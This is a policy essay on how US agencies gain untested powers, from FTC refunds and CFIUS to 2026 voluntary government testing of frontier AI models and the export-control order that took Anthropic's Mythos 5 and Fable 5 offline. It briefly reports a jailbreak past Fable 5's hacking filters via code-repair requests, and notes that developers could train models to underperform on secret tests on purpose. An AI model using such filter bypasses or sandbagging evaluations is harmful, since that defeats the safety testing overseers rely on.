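The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the general federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In 1973 Congress let it ask a court, "in proper cases", for "a permanent injunction", which is an order to do something or stop doing it. The clause didn't mention money. In 1975 Congress let the FTC seek refunds in court, but it first had to win a cease-and-desist order in its own administrative proceedings. It then had to persuade a judge that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

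In the late 1970s the FTC began using the injunction clause to get remedies for customers directly from courts, and in 1981 it turned this into a regular programme against fraud. Beales and Muris, who supervised such cases as officials, explain in *Striking the Proper Balance* (2013) why the programme appealed to officials like them. A swindler could hide the money long before the FTC completed the two-stage procedure. Under the injunction clause, a single judge could freeze the money, stop the scheme and order refunds. They admit that this use of the clause was a "stretch", and that some colleagues argued "with considerable force" that the FTC could get money only under the 1975 law.

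Eight federal appeals courts accepted the FTC's reading. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), they relied on older Supreme Court decisions about other statutes, and reasoned that a judge who can issue an injunction traditionally can also order other fair remedies unless Congress takes that power away. So courts had tested the FTC's power, unlike the SEC's, but not very rigorously. Beales and Muris complain that most courts ignored the words "in proper cases" and nearly ignored the legislative history. They suspect the reason was that the early defendants were such obvious bad actors. If so, the FTC's restraint in choosing its targets helped it win precedents it could later use against other companies.

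The FTC later used the clause more widely. In the late 1990s it also began seeking money in competition cases. It published guidance in 2003 limiting this to "exceptional cases", but withdrew the guidance in 2012. Around then it also obtained $25 million from Reebok and $40 million from Skechers in disputes over advertising claims. Beales and Muris, who had advised Skechers during the investigation, thought this went too far. In the 2019 fiscal year the FTC filed 49 complaints in court and 21 in its own proceedings, and its court cases produced $723.2 million in refunds and surrendered profits.

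Scott Tucker, who controlled several online payday lenders, was the defendant who finally won on this point. A customer who borrowed $300 might expect to repay $390, but would owe $975 unless they noticed the fine print and opted out of automatic renewals. The FTC sued in 2012, and a judge ordered Tucker to pay $1.27 billion. He lost his appeal, although two of the judges doubted that the precedents were right. In 2019 another appeals court, the Seventh Circuit in Chicago, reversed its own precedent and ruled that the clause did not authorise refunds. The Supreme Court took Tucker's case to settle the disagreement.

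The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the FTC in *AMG Capital Management v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). Justice Breyer wrote that an injunction deals with present and future conduct, while a refund makes up for past harm. He also thought Congress would probably not have set the careful conditions it did in 1975 if the FTC could already get the same money without meeting them. The FTC pointed out that Congress had amended the act in 1994 and 2006 without changing the appeals courts' interpretation. Breyer replied that those amendments dealt with other matters, such as where the FTC could sue, and did not show what Congress thought of refunds.

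The FTC had already asked Congress in 2020 for explicit authority to seek refunds. In July 2021 the House voted 221 to 205 to grant it, according to EPIC's *House Passes the Consumer Protection and Recovery Act* (2021). The bill reached the Senate but went no further, according to the bill tracker The Lobby. The FTC can still seek refunds through a slower procedure, and more directly under some narrower laws, such as the children's online privacy law. Congress had let the FTC collect this money for four decades, but didn't restore the power after the Court took it away. This suggests that Congress had left the practice alone more out of inertia than approval.

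### The committee that got a statute

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of officials from several departments that reviews foreign purchases of American companies. President Ford created it by executive order in May 1975, when the public worried that oil-exporting countries would buy up American industry. He told it to monitor foreign investment and review deals that might have major implications for the national interest. It had no power to block a deal, and it met only about ten times in its first five years.

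Officials could sometimes stop a deal anyway. In 1986 the Japanese company Fujitsu proposed to buy most of Fairchild Semiconductor, a California chip maker. The Defense and Commerce departments objected, and Fujitsu withdrew in March 1987. Nobody had prohibited the purchase, so there was no order for a court to review.

The dispute helped persuade Congress to pass the Exon-Florio amendment in 1988, which let the president block or undo a foreign takeover that threatened national security. President Reagan then assigned the job of reviewing deals to the committee, which Congress did not write into law until 2007. Congress's vote for the president's power was a much clearer sign of approval than acquiescence, which has to be inferred from silence.

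But CFIUS is only weak evidence that Congress tends to approve powers that agencies have already taken. Before 1988 the committee could do little more than review deals and advise, so in 1988 Congress was mostly adding a new power. CFIUS is better evidence that an advisory body can become powerful after a single controversial case. CAISI, which has no statute of its own, is now in roughly the position CFIUS was in before 1988.

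The table puts these three cases beside the Council's rules.

| Power | First use | Decision | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC: renewing ten-day suspensions | 1944 | 1978, Supreme Court | 34 | The Court ended the practice and Congress kept the limit |
| FTC: refunds under the injunction clause | Late 1970s | 2021, Supreme Court | Just over 40 | The Court ended the practice; the House voted to restore it but the Senate did not |
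| Council on Environmental Quality: binding rules | 1978 | 2025, president | 46 | The president revoked the underlying order; the Supreme Court never ruled on it |
| CFIUS: reviewing foreign purchases | 1975 | 1988, Congress | 13 | Congress let the president block deals, and wrote the committee into law in 2007 |

Courts and Congress can correct regulators much faster than this. The appeals court in Washington set aside the EPA's monitoring guidance after 19 months, and Congress cancelled the bulletin on car loans after five years. In both cases, well-organised industries faced large costs from a new document and objected before anyone had got used to it.

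### Why so few people sue

Litigants often leave a doubtful power unchallenged because both sides rely on it, as environmental groups and federal agencies relied on the Council's rules. Precedent also discourages challenges. Once several appeals courts had allowed the FTC to obtain refunds, a defendant's lawyer would usually do better to dispute the facts or the amount than to spend a client's money asking judges to overturn those rulings.

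Fear of the regulator also deters challenges. Officials and company lawyers told Parrillo that companies hesitate even to complain to an official's manager. A lawsuit is more hostile and more expensive, and competitors share the benefit for free if it succeeds. A company that expects to need the agency's approval next year may therefore accept a demand it considers unlawful and hope that another company sues.

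The people who challenged these powers were unusual. Sloan had lost his registration as a broker, so the SEC had little left to threaten him with. Canadian Javelin, whose shares the SEC had frozen for more than two years in total, took part in the Supreme Court case only by filing a brief supporting Sloan. Tucker faced an order to pay more than a billion dollars. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the drug industry's trade association filed briefs on his side, which let their members oppose the FTC's power without becoming defendants themselves. Trade associations can reduce the fear of retaliation this way, but they may have to wait years for a suitable case.

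Settlements can keep a case from producing a useful ruling. Beales and Muris list payments of $750,000 from the vacuum-cleaner maker Oreck, $900,000 from the skin-care company Beiersdorf and $2.1 million from NBTY, all in 2010 and 2011. These were established companies, and it was doubtful whether a disputed advertisement was a "proper case" for refunds, but no judge had to decide because they agreed to pay. Settling probably cost each company less than years of litigation and bad publicity. The FTC received money, avoided the risk of an adverse ruling and gained another example for its lawyers to mention in the next negotiation.

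An agency also takes part in many more cases than any one defendant, so it can consider precedent when deciding which to settle. It can settle with a respectable company that has a good legal argument and litigate the same point to judgment against a swindler.

### A truck stop and an old rule

Time limits also used to protect old rules. Most appeals courts that had considered the question counted the six-year deadline for suing from the day an agency published its rule. After the deadline, a company couldn't sue to have the rule struck down, though it could often still challenge the rule in its defence if the agency took enforcement action against it.

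The Supreme Court changed this in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024). In 2011 the Federal Reserve had capped the fee that large banks receive when a customer pays by debit card, at 21 cents plus 0.05% of the sale. Retailers thought the cap was higher than Congress had allowed. Two North Dakota trade associations sued in 2021, and when the government objected that they were too late, they added Corner Post, a truck stop that had opened in 2018, as a plaintiff. The lower courts held that Corner Post's deadline to sue had passed in 2017, before it opened.

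The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the time limit for challenging a rule starts when the rule injures the challenger. Justice Barrett's majority opinion relied on the ordinary meaning of "accrues", under which a claim accrues only once the plaintiff can sue. Justice Jackson, in dissent, predicted a "tsunami" of lawsuits, because a new company can now challenge a rule of almost any age, and an industry that missed the deadline can look for a new company to sue. The decision came three days after *Loper Bright*, so judges hearing these challenges no longer have to defer to the agency. In August 2025 Judge Traynor, who had ruled against the Council earlier that year, struck down the fee cap but left it in force while the Federal Reserve appealed.

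*Corner Post* does less for people who object to guidance. They still need a final agency action to challenge, and most guidance doesn't qualify. Some laws also set shorter deadlines that run from publication, such as 60 days for many rules under the Clean Air Act. Neither Sloan nor Tucker needed the decision, which gives companies more time to sue but doesn't make them any less afraid of their regulator.

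### The powers nobody has tested

We know about the SEC's renewals and the FTC's refunds because somebody eventually challenged them in court. Powers that nobody has challenged don't appear in the law reports, however long they have lasted, so these cases don't show that doubtful powers get corrected after about forty years.

Suppose that agencies began using 100 doubtful powers in 1980. Courts struck down 20 of them after five years and another ten after forty years, and nobody ever tested the other 70. Someone who read only the judgments would find 30 powers, all struck down after an average of about 17 years. But the 70 untested powers would still be in use after 46 years.

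The cases in the table probably overstate how long a typical correction takes, because they are famous partly for lasting so long. Lawyers are more likely to remember a 13-year suspension under a ten-day power than guidance that a court set aside within months. By contrast, reading only judgments can make correction look too common, as the invented numbers above show. It's hard to say which error is larger. An untested power also isn't necessarily unlawful, since people may leave it alone because everyone agrees that the agency has it.

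A fair sample would have to start from each power's first use, before anyone knew how it would turn out. Researchers could search the regulations, executive orders and guidance from one year, say 1980, list the new powers that agencies claimed, and draw some at random. Lawyers who didn't know the outcomes could judge how clearly a statute supported each one. The researchers would then follow each power to the present and record whether a court ruled on it, Congress approved or cancelled it, the agency dropped it, or officials still use it. They would count powers still in use as having lasted at least 46 years.

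The guidance portals that the Pacific Legal Foundation used wouldn't be enough for this, because agencies were told to list the guidance still in effect, so a sample would miss what they had withdrawn. Researchers would also need records of complaints and settlements to distinguish a power that everyone accepted from one that companies resented but were afraid to challenge. The hardest powers to sample would be those that officials exercise without a document, for example by calling a company and suggesting that it wait.

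## Whether voluntary government testing of AI models stays voluntary

In June 2026 two White House offices asked OpenAI to delay releasing its next model to the general public. OpenAI waited, although no law required it to and President Trump had signed an order earlier that month disclaiming any licensing of AI models. Companies had been giving the US government early access to their models under voluntary agreements since 2024, and the request started an argument about whether they could still refuse.

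### Testing by agreement

In 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the agreements gave the government access to each company's major new models before and after release. They didn't provide for public reports on the tests, and several other frontier developers had not signed one.

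The Trump administration kept the arrangement when it renamed the institute CAISI in 2025, and later expanded it. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the administration's AI plan and made CAISI the industry's main contact for testing. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models (Tillipman, 2026, *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*). According to the published descriptions, the agreements let CAISI examine a model but gave it no say over the release.

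Officials had recently become more worried about what they might find in testing. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. It gave Mythos to selected partners first so that they could strengthen their defences before the technology spread (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

The president pulled an earlier version of the order on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would slow American companies in their competition with China. Tillipman thinks a narrower worry, that voluntary review could become licensing, was more revealing. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14. The version the president signed on 2 June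 allowed up to 30 days.

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up the review process. They were to do so in consultation with several White House officials and the Commerce Department.

Clause 3(a) requires them to develop a classified set of tests for how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. They must also choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see the assessment of its own model. Tillipman points out that the director can make a decision without a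 request from the developer.

Clause 3(b) calls for officials to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The framework would let a developer ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

The 30 days run up to the date when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", though many press reports describe them as a wait before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no limit on how long a model may then stay with those partners, and never defines who can be one. Industry got the window cut from 90 days to 30, but this shortened only the first stage of a process that could in principle go on indefinitely.

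Under clause 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Officials therefore can't use section 3 as the source of a licensing power, but they can still use powers they hold under other laws, which clause 5(a) expressly preserves. This makes clause 3(c) narrower than the ban on licensing that some people take it to be. Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against Anthropic, which had to withdraw its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

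The government also gave up very little by including the disclaimer. The order cites no particular statute, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly have stopped a mandatory permit system without a statutory basis.

Under clause 5(c), which is standard wording, nobody can enforce the order in court. A developer that objected to an NSA designation would also face the other obstacles. The designation doesn't by itself oblige the developer to do anything, so a judge might well decide it isn't a final action and decline to review it.

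### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

Officials intervened in a release weeks before the framework was due on 1 August. In late June the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Its source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

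OpenAI launched a limited preview on 26 June. The Next Web (2026) put the number of partners at roughly 20. Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. In its statement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that the government had to clear customers first. Only a clearance requirement would have taken the final decision on each customer away from OpenAI.

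OpenAI was openly reluctant, saying this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light", and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview. Altman had told staff he hoped for a delay of a couple of weeks, which is about how long the government held the model back.

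A White House official rejected the phrase "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". But OpenAI itself said it had received a green light, according to Smillie (2026) in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*. Both sides could be right, as they could about the car-loan bulletin, because OpenAI acted as if it needed permission even though the law didn't require it.

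Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but didn't say what they were, which makes it hard to judge whether the delay was worthwhile. It probably was if officials found a serious flaw and OpenAI fixed it, whether or not the process is called voluntary, but the delay is harder to justify if the changes were mostly meant to reassure nervous officials.

CAISI supplied the expertise and did the testing, but it doesn't seem to have made the decisions. White House offices made the request, and Altman negotiated with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In the earlier cases, agency staff expanded their own authority, but here any power gained went to the president's appointees.

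### A finished framework that outsiders can't read

The White House said on 3 August that it had met its deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The White House doesn't intend to publish it, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies will see the details.

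The order classifies the benchmark, and Axios reported that the threshold is classified too, but the order does not make the framework itself secret. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

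There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train a model to do well on them, or to do badly on purpose. Tillipman, who is otherwise very critical, agrees. But this reasoning doesn't apply to the rules on how long a review lasts, who can be a trusted partner, or what a developer can do if it disagrees. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to export controls on encryption and computer hardware, where for decades the government published the thresholds, such as encryption key length, and kept its own assessment methods classified.

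Secrecy also removes the best defence of ordinary guidance, which is that companies are better off knowing what officials think. A company inside the process still gets that benefit, but a start-up that hasn't been invited doesn't know whether the model it is training will need a review, and neither do its investors.

Outsiders lost another source of information in June. About a week after the president signed the order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its assessments while they implemented the order, though the tests continued.

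### The argument that this is licensing

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argued as soon as the order came out that it would create an involuntary system of preapproval. By 26 June he thought events had proved him right. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get its licence. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, similarly called the arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in a remark that PYMNTS reprinted.

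Adam Conner makes the argument most fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He writes that the government's steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, even though no single step amounts to licensing. In his view, the action against Anthropic served as the threat. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing Anthropic lose its two best products, and every later developer has seen that happen too.

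Conner also worries about abuse. A president could secretly make one political party a trusted partner before an election but not the other, or hold back one company's model while a rival in which his family had invested released its own. Conner doesn't claim that either has happened. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and thinks Congress may need to give the executive a temporary power to restrict dangerous models. So he mainly objects to one man holding this power without a statute, published rules or a judge.

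AI developers are also much like the carmakers in Parrillo's study, who couldn't risk a long wait for approval. A frontier model loses much of its value if a competitor releases a better one during the wait. Even a few weeks' delay could matter, so a developer may lose more by arguing with officials than by giving in.

The argument's main weakness is that it relies heavily on a single delayed launch. There is also some evidence that OpenAI would have cooperated without the threat. Axios's source said the company had been working with the administration on this release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. But companies can accept testing more easily than a restricted launch, and the request to restrict this one came after Anthropic's withdrawal.

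### The argument that it is not

The order's text supports taking the word "voluntary" at face value, since it asks companies to take part and sets no penalty for refusing. The Congressional Research Service warned that the process could have gaps if major developers declined, which assumes that they can decline. The officials who wanted a larger role had to accept a shorter window and a disclaimer before the president would sign.

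The industry also welcomed the order. Altman said it "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step. Victoria Espinel, head of the trade group Business Software Alliance, approved of its "voluntary and phased approach" in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. Companies would presumably have complained more if they thought they were losing control of their products.

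This welcome is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company may praise the government out of fear or because it expects to gain from a review. Just Security argues that the big developers stand to gain, because they help write the rules and become "trusted partners" of the state while smaller rivals struggle to catch up. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that the preview of the framework largely left out open-source developers, who let anyone download their models. The welcome therefore shows that the largest companies could accept the arrangement, but not that a smaller one could refuse it.

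The lack of a written penalty is also only partly reassuring. The law firm Arnold & Porter's blog post *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the order does not specify what happens to a company that stays out, and that agencies could add incentives of their own.

On the evidence from June and July, "licensing" describes the pressure accurately but is slightly misleading about the system. A company that applies for an ordinary licence can usually find out what it must prove, and can appeal if it loses. OpenAI had neither protection, and it had no legal duty to apply. The testing was still binding in practice, even though there was no document for OpenAI to read.

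### How a customer's preference becomes a requirement

The government can also put pressure on AI companies by deciding what to buy. Tillipman, a specialist in government contract law, argues that purchasing could make the review compulsory in practice while the disclaimer stays true. The leading developers all sell to the federal government and want to sell more. They had also seen a contract dispute with Anthropic earlier in the year lead the government to label the company a supply-chain risk and order agencies to stop using its technology. A court has temporarily blocked both measures.

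She describes three routes. In one, Congress could write a purchasing rule into law, as it did when it required agencies to buy technology that disabled people can use. Sellers found it cheaper to make all their products accessible than to keep a separate federal version, so the rule also changed what they sold to other customers.

The executive branch could also act alone. A president issues an order, the White House budget office turns it into a memo, and agencies write the memo into contracts. This has already happened with another AI policy. In 2025 Trump issued an order against "woke AI", and the budget office followed it with principles on unbiased AI. The Department of Energy then told its contracting staff to put a matching clause in contracts. It treated compliance as "material" to winning a contract and getting paid, and warned that companies could lose their contracts for not complying.

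The least visible way for the review to become mandatory requires no general policy. A single agency can give credit for taking part when it compares bids. Suppose it scores bids out of 100 and reserves ten points for evidence of security. One company's model has been through the federal review and gets nine points. A rival's hasn't, and its own test reports earn five. The rival is free to skip the review, but it starts four points behind and will probably sign up before it bids again. Once nearly all the bidders have signed up, the agency loses very little by requiring the review.

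Agencies have an innocent reason to do this, since most can't test a frontier model for hacking ability themselves and no official wants to be responsible for choosing a model that causes a disaster. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to support testing for a central platform where agencies try out AI. Under the order, the cybersecurity agency must also help federal agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure get covered models where appropriate, so the label is already linked to government customers.

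The requirement could also reach companies that sell nothing to the government. The Energy Department's clause applies to subcontractors at every level. Even without such a clause, a contractor can face heavy liability for a false statement about compliance, so it has good reason to demand the same promises from its AI suppliers.

Tillipman offers two precedents. FedRAMP, the federal programme for checking the security of cloud services, began as guidance from the White House budget office on how agencies should authorise them. It quickly became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to the government, and Congress later put it into law. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) grew out of a 2010 executive order on how the government handles sensitive but unclassified information. The Pentagon built a cybersecurity scheme for its suppliers on that order, and a defence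 purchasing regulation now lets it require a particular level of certification in a contract.

In both programmes, the framework outlasted the people who started it, and requirements arrived long after the document that made them possible. CMMC also shows that industry can push back, since contractors narrowed it and delayed it for years. But Tillipman chose two programmes that did become compulsory. Estimating how often this happens would also require counting the federal frameworks that stayed optional, and few articles cover those. The two programmes were also tied directly to purchasing from the beginning, because they concerned how contractors protect the government's own information. A review of whether a model should be released to the public is further from an ordinary buyer's concerns.

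Frontier reviews are also less transparent than FedRAMP. A cloud company could read FedRAMP's requirements and work out what compliance would cost. A bidder that lost points for lacking a frontier review could challenge the scoring of its bid, but Tillipman doubts that the challenge could reach the underlying classified benchmark.

Her account is still a forecast. She published it on 23 June, before the GPT-5.6 preview, and cites no contract that already rewards or requires the new review. Officials put pressure on OpenAI that week simply by asking. I therefore wouldn't use procurement to explain the summer's events, but it may matter more later, when the officials who made those phone calls have left.

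### Releases since September

OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, after the government had reviewed it. Astra was the first model the company rated as having "critical" cyber capability, its own label for models that need stronger safeguards. Altman stressed that the review process was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

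This review seems to have gone much more smoothly than the one in June. Altman told reporters that officials had asked for no changes to OpenAI's safety measures, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. OpenAI again released the model in stages, starting with approved members of its cyber-defence programme and selected businesses, and planned to give paying users access within days.

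Altman had predicted in July that the next round would be easier because OpenAI now understood the process. A company that knows what officials want can make the changes before they ask, so a lack of requests doesn't necessarily show that the government lets most models through with little scrutiny.

Google had also given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July. Press coverage names no developer that has declined a review, though a company that refused would have little reason to announce it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models it covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments. A later joint commitment between the White House and leading developers didn't clear this up, since the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier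 AI Is an Innovative Solution* found it unclear on when and why the government may intervene.

### What would settle the dispute

Universal participation can't settle whether the testing is voluntary. Every developer will take part if the review is licensing in practice and refusing is too dangerous, but they will also all take part if they find it useful and easy to complete.

The best evidence of whether the review is voluntary would come from a developer refusing it. Suppose a developer releases a model above the NSA's threshold without a review, and a competitor releases a reviewed model of about the same ability. If officials restrict neither model, and the first developer keeps its federal contracts over the next year or so, the review is voluntary. If they restrict only the unreviewed model, or its developer starts losing contracts without another good explanation, the review is in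 effect a licence. If they restrict both, they are probably acting on the danger of the models, and the question is whether the law they used allows it.

A smaller test would be almost as informative. De Mooy proposes that if the 30 days run out before officials have finished, the developer should be free to release unless the government invokes a specific legal power. If a developer released its model on day 31 without an answer and suffered no consequences, that would be good evidence against Ball and Conner's argument.

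Neither test may ever happen, so records of the reviews would help. De Mooy wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. Researchers would also need to know when each model was ready and what changes officials requested. They could then compare developers that depend on federal contracts with those that don't. If only the dependent developers wait for officials to finish, Tillipman's explanation looks right. If both groups wait, the pressure has another source, perhaps fear of export controls.

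A model may come out late because its developer is waiting for officials or because the developer doesn't think it's ready, so release dates alone would be easy to misread. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that by 30 November the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were pointing to their own decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of safety standards.

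## The 2026 export-control order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that took its two newest models offline for 18 days. He relied on export-control law, which lets the government require licences before companies send sensitive goods and technology abroad. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time officials had used that law to control access to an AI model. Officials withdrew the order before any court ruled on it.

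### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic had released the models on 9 June. Mythos 5 is especially good at finding security flaws in software, and Anthropic intended it for government bodies and selected companies. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters to block help with hacking. Researchers, reportedly at Amazon, found a jailbreak, or way around the filters, and senior officials learned of it. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

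Anthropic described the problem very differently in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the jailbreak mostly involved asking the model to read and fix some code, and exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had also spent weeks testing the filters with the US government before the launch, but this voluntary cooperation did not protect it from the order.

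The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff and foreigners living in the United States, except permanent residents and some protected groups such as refugees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

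The penalties help explain why Anthropic didn't wait. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021), a wilful violation can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. The maximum civil fine is at least $300,000 per violation. If officials had counted 1,000 foreign customers as 1,000 violations, civil fines alone could have reached $300 million.

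On 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the order to let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place until 30 June, when he withdrew the controls on both models.

In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards for current and future releases. It also trained a new filter that blocked the jailbreak more than 99% of the time, and CAISI agreed after its own tests that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. He set no criteria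 for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane, a law firm, represented a customer suing over the order, so it isn't neutral, but its description of the letter's terms is specific.

### The two provisions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, normally publishes lists of items that need a licence. It can also use an "is informed" letter to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for something that didn't require one before. BIS has regularly used these letters to stop American firms from supplying chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Anthropic order used the same type of letter, but it was unusual in covering nearly every foreigner in the world.

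Lutnick cited two provisions. One was a regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence for "specific exports" of an item if there is an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence bodies in certain countries will get it. Those countries include China, Russia, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians and Germans. The government can answer that the regulation also mentions the risk of "diversion". A customer in Canada could be a front for Russian military intelligence, or could pass on what the model produced. But this reasoning would support a worldwide licence requirement for almost any useful software, and the phrase "specific exports" suggests BIS should identify something narrower.

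The regulation also defines military-intelligence use narrowly, as developing, operating or maintaining items on certain military lists in support of an intelligence unit in the armed forces. If Russian officers used Fable 5 to break into a power company, that might not count unless their hacking tools were on one of those lists. Lutnick didn't say which military-intelligence use he had in mind.

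The other provision was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the 2018 act. It allows the Commerce Secretary to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies* notes that the act doesn't define those words. The act does expressly permit "interim controls", such as informing someone that they need a licence, which is what Lutnick did.

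But the provision in the U.S. Code covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under that subsection, several departments must identify the technologies together through a regular process that includes notice and comment. Published accounts of the order don't mention any such process for AI models. The government could argue that an interim control would be useless in an emergency if officials first had to invite comments. That is a reasonable policy argument, but it doesn't fit the wording very well, because interim controls seem meant for the gap between identifying a technology and publishing a regulation about it. This may be the weakest part of the order, although most published criticism concerns a different question.

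### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Under the 2018 act, an export includes both sending an item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the second kind a "deemed export" because the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. An engineer in Ohio who gives a Chinese colleague the controlled plans for a jet engine has made a deemed export, even if the plans never leave the office.

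Suppose a Canadian programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to repair some code. The model stays on Anthropic's servers, which receive her request and send back text. If she makes the same request while visiting Boston, nothing crosses a border, so the order can apply only if Anthropic has "released" the model's technology to her.

Rozenshtein considers three things Anthropic might have exported, starting with the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy, so they fit the idea of controlled technology well. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including some of the people best able to fix the flaw.

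The model's answers might also count as controlled technology. The act defines technology to include information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, so working attack code might qualify if it helped someone build a hacking tool that was already subject to export controls. Anthropic clearly sends the model's answers to users. However, Lutnick's order covered the models, not particular answers, and he didn't identify any controlled item that the models were necessary for, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) observes. This theory also doesn't obviously justify blocking someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. The government would have to show that the filters were too unreliable to safely let any foreigner use the models.

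In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology isn't a release because it doesn't reveal the technology. Someone who chats with Fable 5 doesn't see its weights, design or source code, so Harvard Law Review calls it a considerable stretch to treat the exchange as a release of the model.

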